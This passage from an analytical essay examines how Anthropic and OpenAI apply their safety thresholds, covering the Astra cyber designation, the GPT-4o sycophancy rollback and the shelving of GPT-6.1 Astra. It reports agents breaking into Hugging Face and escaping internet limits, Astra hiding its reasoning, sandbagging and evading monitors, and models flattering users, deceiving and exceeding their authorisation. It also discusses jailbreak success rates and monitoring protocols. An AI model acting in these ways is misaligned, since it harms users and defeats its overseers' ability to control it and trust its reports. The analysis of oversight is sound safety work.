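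Outside review began as an experiment when Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review a pilot sabotage report on Opus 4, which the policy didn't require at the time. METR (2026) later received the unredacted text of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Government institutes in the US and UK also tested Opus 4.6 before release, but the subjects Anthropic lists for those tests are weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards and misalignment, and don't include the research threshold, which rested on the survey.

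METR's review of the survey found the missing answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report as a result. METR also obtained the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. However, it started work on 6 March and published on 8 May, three months after the release, so the review could correct Anthropic's reasoning but came too late to change the decision. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, and as long as a company can suppress an unfavourable review, readers can't be sure that the published reviews are typical. Anthropic didn't use the veto or request any redactions, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only.

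### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

Anthropic has since switched to asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This question fits the danger better than the old one. METR had objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone, for instance if models ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction. Such a model could be dangerous without meeting the old criterion.

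The new measure is hard to apply because progress may also speed up when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so someone has to estimate how fast it would have been without AI. The requirement that the change be "sustained" also delays the answer. If the rate of progress doubled and Anthropic needed six months to confirm it, the company would by then have made a year's progress at the old rate. METR had asked for earlier signs, such as changes in the efficiency of training methods and in research spending.

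One possible early sign is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling.

Both findings can be true, because the share of work that a model leads is not the same as the speed of the whole. Suppose Claude leads a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people would, while the rest continues at its old pace. Then

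overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 26%, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, even if Claude finishes its share instantly. Claude would have to lead at least half of the work for this effect alone to double the pace.

The calculation doesn't rule out a doubling, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. If that help made the remaining 74% of the work 1.5 times as fast, and Claude's own share took almost no time, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But progress doesn't rise in proportion to research work, because experiments have to wait for chips and many ideas fail. If progress grew only with the square root of the work done, twice the work would give 1.4 times the progress. The 1.5 times speedup and the square root are invented, but they show that an index of 26% is compatible with different rates of acceleration.

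The ratings are also open to doubt because Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led. A model might give too much credit to whichever participant wrote the most text, or too little to the person who chose the problem. Such an error would affect the level of the index more than its trend, if the same model rated both months by the same method. Independent people could check a random sample of the ratings much more easily than a claim about the pace of progress.

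The September finding was consistent with what Anthropic had reported in July, that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. The company's August Risk Report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", although the security blogger thought the company seemed noticeably less confident in the rating than before.

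Replacing a measure after models have caught up with it invites suspicion, even when the new one is better. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

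In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, less than two months after the Opus 5.5 card reported no sustained doubling. The company did not wait for that measure to confirm that it had met the threshold, just as it had not waited for the trial to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. For Opus 4, in May 2025, the rule had specified which safeguards would follow, but in November Anthropic was still working out the implications.

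## OpenAI's capability levels and the Astra decision

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached Critical, its highest danger level, the company would halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, its tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical in hacking. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical, and released it on 3 September.

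### The two ceilings of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its rule, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and do AI research.

OpenAI rated each model twice in each category. Staff first tested it without safeguards, using tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, then repeated the tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

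In cybersecurity, a model rated medium made skilled attackers more productive, for instance by halving the time key tasks took them. A high one could develop demonstration attacks on well-defended targets without human help. A critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

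Safeguards therefore had to bring a high model down one level before release, and a critical model down two. OpenAI said limiting access to trusted parties could count as a safeguard. For a critical model, it also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

A forecast could trigger the rule too. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model in training will be rated critical for hacking within six months. The company stops training it until safeguards can keep the rating at high. OpenAI also planned to retest whenever effective compute more than doubled, a lower threshold than Anthropic's fourfold increase.

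Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought the critical thresholds were too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he also warned that the framework relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed both ceilings. It replaced them two months later.

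### What the 2025 version changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

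OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because it had not used them in practice. No model had reached High, so OpenAI had not needed to bring one back down to Medium. But Medium was also the highest level at which its published rules allowed release, and OpenAI did not state another level to replace it.

The company also stopped rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now called this method flawed, with good reason, since a model that refuses every test question scores zero even if a persistent attacker could still get an answer. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how often attackers get past the refusals or how quickly staff detect misuse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible, but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance and so contain little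 firm commitment.

OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for hacking and raised it for biology. For hacking, Critical now requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software. For biology, a model that let anyone make a known weapon was Critical in 2023 but would only be High in 2025.

OpenAI also tracked fewer categories:

- It moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage policies, because the harm didn't meet its definition of severe.
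- It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, partly because outsiders can't fully study weapons development without classified information.
- It split autonomy, kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category, and moved self-replication and long independent action to the research list.

The research topics have no High or Critical level. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument about persuasion unconvincing. He doubted that a response by society at large would be enough against a model at the old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

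### What the advisers and the chief executive may decide

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds. The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff from across the company.

If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model hasn't reached the level. Otherwise it can decide that the model has, or order a "deep dive" such as expert attacks, outside testing or a laboratory study. Its "holistic judgment" can take into account doubts about the tests. A high score therefore starts an inquiry but doesn't decide the outcome, much like Google's alert threshold.

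The SAG also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them.

Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Under the 2023 text, leadership would consult the board about the members, but the 2025 text doesn't mention this. The rule thus allows discretion in both directions, and only the board can overrule the chief executive.

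A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area where another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also stay more protective than the competitor, which requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

Competitors can affect a decision even if OpenAI never invokes this clause. When the SAG judges safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its announcements about Astra.

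### High as a precaution

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, became the first model OpenAI treated as High, in the biology category. OpenAI applied the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its preparations a month earlier, including stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts.

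In February 2026, OpenAI made the same choice in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In both cases it used its discretion to tighten the rule, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. This was relatively easy because OpenAI could still release a model designated High once the safeguards were ready. A precautionary Critical designation would be harder because OpenAI would also have to restrict its own research.

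### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It announced the next day that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the Astra assessment was preliminary and not yet a Critical classification. OpenAI nevertheless began applying stricter controls.

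OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence for the final classification. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the test was saturated and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than Sol while producing much less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

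Experts then tested Astra on well-defended software. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence because a working attack proves the ability, whereas a failed attempt might only reflect poor elicitation. OpenAI still had to judge whether they met the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems. It described successes against a browser and an operating system and could have argued that these weren't enough, but it chose the stricter reading.

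### The safeguards and their limits

OpenAI wanted to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. It addressed criminal use by training the model to refuse more reliably, adding filters and applying stricter limits to suspicious accounts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing demonstration exploits. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

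In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests and Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models.

The remaining 8.5% also matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

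1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 51%

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the filters and avoid losing the account. The figure shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It set up tests in which a model facing a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

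Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside signs that the model recognises when it is being tested.

Monitoring became harder at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. These results show that one of the main safeguards had weakened when OpenAI needed it more, though not that Astra would evade monitoring unprompted, since OpenAI had mostly instructed it to do so in these tests.

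### The training pauses of August 2026

Both the threshold and a security breach led to OpenAI's pauses. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

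OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the other measures:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August.
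- From 7 August, it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. A significant number of tasks were still on hold eleven days later.

OpenAI links the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause can't count as an effect of the Critical threshold alone. The third measure follows more directly from the rule.

The new monitoring system uses detectors that check the model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the detection. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as running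 the models it monitors.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any rule that assigns safeguards by estimated capability has this weakness, since underestimating a model leads to safeguards that are too weak.

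### Whether the old rule would have allowed the release

OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The restrictions applied only to advanced hacking. The table compares the decision with both versions of the rule.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Exploits across all software, or novel attacks from a general goal | Exploits in many well-defended critical systems, or novel attacks from a general goal | Designated Critical on 1 September |
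| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the rating to high or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards | Some work paused, some continued under stricter controls |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the rating to medium or below | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Broad release with limits on advanced hacking |
| Alignment | Dependable evidence that the model won't start critical-level tasks by itself | Safeguards against misaligned actions | Better test results than Sol, but harder to monitor |

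Astra might not have met the first part of the 2023 definition of critical, since breaking into a browser and an operating system is far from breaking into all software. The part about novel attacks is the same in both versions. But even a high rating would have required safeguards that lowered it to medium.

Limiting the most dangerous uses to trusted testers fits the 2023 text well, because OpenAI had named this as a possible safeguard. The broad release is harder to judge. The public version might have passed as medium if it reliably refuses to write demonstration exploits for well-defended targets, but it would not have if attackers can get past the refusals and filters with moderate effort. OpenAI stopped rating protected models in 2025, so it has no score to settle this.

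The evidence on alignment fits OpenAI's 2023 text less well. In that text, OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that a critical model would not act on its own. Astra's results are encouraging, but OpenAI warns that they don't establish reliability across settings, and its monitors can miss things. A strict reader of the 2023 text would probably have asked for more evidence before a broad release.

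The timing also differed from the 2023 example, which assumed six months' warning. Safeguards had to be in place by the time a model reached critical, but OpenAI discovered in August that it might already have a model at that level, and some of its internal work did not yet meet the controls it now considered necessary. It released Astra 27 days after the first announcement.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the 2025 text. It restarted the large training run four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. It had set new safety requirements by then, and these may count as specified safeguards under the framework. But the framework lists detailed security controls only for High models, so outsiders have no published standard for Critical models to compare those requirements with.

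### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it announced that the framework would "evolve" to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI designated and released Astra under the existing framework.

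No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but OpenAI (2026) says that document explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements and that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the structured safety arguments the company thinks developers should write before they continue a major training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify those guidelines.

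Meanwhile, OpenAI changed its practice. A security lapse on 20 September led it to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and mentions that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The post says only that the SAG "may" review these decisions, whereas under the 2025 framework it reviews every covered deployment. This could be loose wording, but the new framework will need to specify whether SAG review is mandatory.

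OpenAI also opened some of this work to outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. These assessors can report problems, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability levels. The main indicator would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

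perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. The quantity inside the brackets is the cross-entropy loss that Anthropic planned to use to track effective compute in 2023.

The indicator has similar weaknesses here. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's idea for the first threshold is more promising. It would focus on how well people can monitor a model, and Astra did worse than Sol on this measure.

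### How far OpenAI moved its own thresholds

Critics can point to a suspicious pattern in OpenAI's decisions. The company removed the medium ceiling three months before it first treated a model as High, and it announced a rewrite of the framework days after a model came close to Critical. In 2023, it said that reaching the highest level would be a reason to stop development unless safeguards reduced the risk, but in 2026 it released a model at that level within a month of the first warning.

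OpenAI's defence is that it wrote the thresholds well before any model came near them, and the record supports this. The company called its levels speculative from the start, and nobody in 2023 could have known which hacking tests would matter or how well safeguards would work. The revisions also don't all favour OpenAI. The new wording made the Critical level for hacking easier to reach, and the company rated Astra Critical when it could have argued for High.

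Better evidence about models is a good reason to redefine Critical, but it doesn't explain why a release should depend on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk instead of a rating that outsiders can compare with a stated ceiling. OpenAI separately justified that change by pointing to the flaw in retesting protected models, but it could have replaced the old ceiling with a measurable one, such as a maximum success rate for expert attackers with a given budget.

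Rewriting the framework in August would have made the suspicion worse, because OpenAI would have known Astra's results while it chose the new wording. Keeping the old text at least gave outsiders a fixed standard for judging the release. The better time to rewrite it was earlier in 2026, after OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution and before anyone had tested Astra for Critical.

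## Two OpenAI releases judged on model behaviour: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's capability levels cover a few kinds of catastrophic harm, so a model can stay below all of them and still treat its users badly. Two of OpenAI's release decisions were based on such behaviour. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after good results in tests and user trials, but withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's results in alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer and users intend.

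### The checks before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of two accounts the company published after the withdrawal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated GPT-4o praised its users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health and make them emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

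OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways:

- Offline evaluations measured its performance in mathematics, coding and chat, as well as its personality. The results generally looked good, especially on behaviour.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. A bad result could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress.
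- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. They seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The numbers were good, but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It writes only that "we" decided, so the public record doesn't identify the person or committee responsible.

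The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users posted screenshots of the model's replies. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why approval rose as the model got worse

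ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on those ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. In this phase of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. A simplified version with two signals is

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user approval

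where w is the weight on user approval. Take an invented case in which someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.25, the frank reply wins by 0.75 to about 0.68. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Once w exceeds 0.4, training moves the model from frankness to flattery, so user approval rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the quality that the primary reward measures falls.

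In the same example, changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If two changes each raise w by 0.25, the frank reply still wins when OpenAI tests either one alone, but not when it combines them. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with GPT-4o. The update also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

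The A/B test was a poor way to detect this because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to earn approval will probably get more of them. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the update was better for users. The ratings were also immediate. Someone may be pleased when ChatGPT endorses their anger, then a week later regret acting on it. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

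An average can also hide harm that users do notice. Suppose 2% of conversations concern a serious personal decision, and approval in those falls from 60% to 30%. If approval in all other conversations rises from 60% to 65%, the overall rate still rises to about 64%.

### A rule without a test for flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also studying emotional reliance and a model's tendency to mirror its user. But none of this work had become part of the release process, which had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered users who wanted to do harm, rather than well-meaning users whom a flattering model might harm.

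OpenAI could have added a safety margin by requiring much higher scores on its existing tests and still released the update, because none of those tests measured whether the model flattered people. The testers were the only people in the process who noticed a problem, and they could not describe it precisely or stop the launch.

In response, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B test looked good. It also announced other changes:

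- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give the testers' impressions more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.
- In training, it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

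The commitment to block launches gives OpenAI discretion to tighten the rule, which is safer than discretion to loosen it. A tester's bad impression can now stop a model with good scores, but a good impression doesn't excuse a failed safety test. OpenAI didn't specify how strong a doubt must be to block a launch or who decides. Experienced testers probably find something odd in most updates, so a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. OpenAI could learn how much weight to give these remarks by recording them before each launch and later checking which ones identified a real problem.

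### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

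Most of the other details come from a Wall Street Journal report, which other outlets summarised in articles such as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. These summaries sometimes differ on whether a claim comes from Jain or the newspaper. The table separates what OpenAI has said on the record from what only the press has reported.

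| Claim about GPT-6.1 Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It fell short on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work | Jain, in a direct quotation |
| It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks | Jain, as the press paraphrases her remarks |
| It was more deceptive than its predecessor | The Wall Street Journal, according to Rai; Jain, according to Asianet Newsable |
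| It tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe | NDTV Profit, without a named source |
| OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later GPT-6 versions | Asianet Newsable, without a quotation |
| OpenAI held it back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards | OpenAI, in its November post on managing risk |

OpenAI appears not to have published the model's scores on these tests or any threshold the model had to reach. Asianet Newsable writes of "deployment thresholds", but Jain's "bar" could equally have been an overall judgment of the results. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, which leaves open whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company.

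It is also unclear whether the standard was absolute or relative to the previous model. A relative standard would stop OpenAI from releasing a model that was more deceptive than the last one, but would allow whatever faults the last one had. An absolute standard would avoid this, but OpenAI would need to work out how much deception is tolerable in a model that millions of people use, and there is no established method for this.

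OpenAI hasn't named the people who made the decision. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision, but the framework's thresholds are for dangerous capabilities. It isn't clear whether the same procedure applied to a failure of honesty and restraint.

### Persistence and overreach

GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement and its failures may be related. A model that gives up less easily may also be less willing to stop when it lacks permission. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks, 10 of which can't be finished without exceeding its permissions. An agent that respects the limits can complete at most 90, while one that ignores them can complete all 100. If the second agent also conceals how it did so, a user who sees only the finished work will prefer it. The completion rate would then reward overreach, just as thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery. OpenAI hasn't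 said that this happened in training, but it would explain why the model got better on one measure and worse on the others.

OpenAI had different kinds of evidence for the two release decisions. In 2025, the case against GPT-4o consisted of a few testers' impressions. In 2026, OpenAI's own tests had found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and it concerned deception, which OpenAI had by then promised to treat as a reason to block a launch. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model on impressions alone, which was the harder part of the commitment.

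The circumstances also made caution easier to choose, so the decision is only limited evidence of what OpenAI would do with less scrutiny. The company did give up a launch just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a competing model. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused training after another agent got round its internet restrictions. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew acted beyond its authority would have been very hard to defend that week.

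### From research to internal use to release

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on the day of the cancellation. In November it described what it checks in the safety reviews between research, internal use and public release. The fullest account of the November document is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Move | What changes | What OpenAI checks first |
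|---|---|---|
| Research to internal use | The model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack, source code and company systems | Tests for specific failures, such as getting round security limits; replays of past Codex work to measure the model's general tendencies; how easily monitors can follow what it does; filters against cyber and biological misuse, set up as for the public |
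| Internal use to public release | Many more users and tasks, including people who want to cause harm | More alignment and safety tests; automated attacks on the most advanced models' safeguards; outside testing of the most capable models; any change in behaviour that alerts from internal use reveal |

At the public stage, OpenAI also publishes the results of its capability and safety tests in a system card. The published descriptions list kinds of evidence but apparently no scores that a model must reach. According to these descriptions, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. Staff can't use a completely isolated model for real work, so OpenAI needs better evidence about the model itself before internal use.

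It is sensible to review a model when it moves to internal use, because much of the danger begins there. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which, according to 日本時事新聞, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the technical recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding a model that completes a task by exploiting a flaw in it. They should measure how often the model recognises a test, and set limits on how high that rate can go before it blocks further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from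 monitors. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

Another recommendation, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, is that several senior managers review the safety argument for a training run, each with the power to veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research managers responsible for the run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety argument and any incident.

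Individual vetoes make it harder for one confident executive to push a run through. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it is

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

The drawback is more needless delays. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a sound run, the three together would block 27% of sound runs. In practice, both figures would be lower, because the reviewers work for the same company and read the same document, so their judgments aren't independent.

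The guidelines also recommend that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Eight days earlier, on 20 September, an agent in training had used a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at it three minutes later. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run, longer than the 30 minutes it had allowed in August for its most serious alerts. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the delay came after someone had started looking at the alert.

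### A safety argument instead of a pass mark

OpenAI wants the documentation for a training run to eventually become a safety case, the kind of argument Google's staff wrote before the launch of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed it for AI developers, arguing that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including internally.

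With a pass mark, the developer compares a score with a threshold. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups now working at OpenAI, will examine an argument of this kind. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess about whether models secretly work against their developer:

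1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. A clean record in internal use is reassuring only if monitors would have noticed an attempt. If the monitors flag nothing in N independent tasks and catch a share d of all attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of attempts is roughly

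3 ÷ (N × d)

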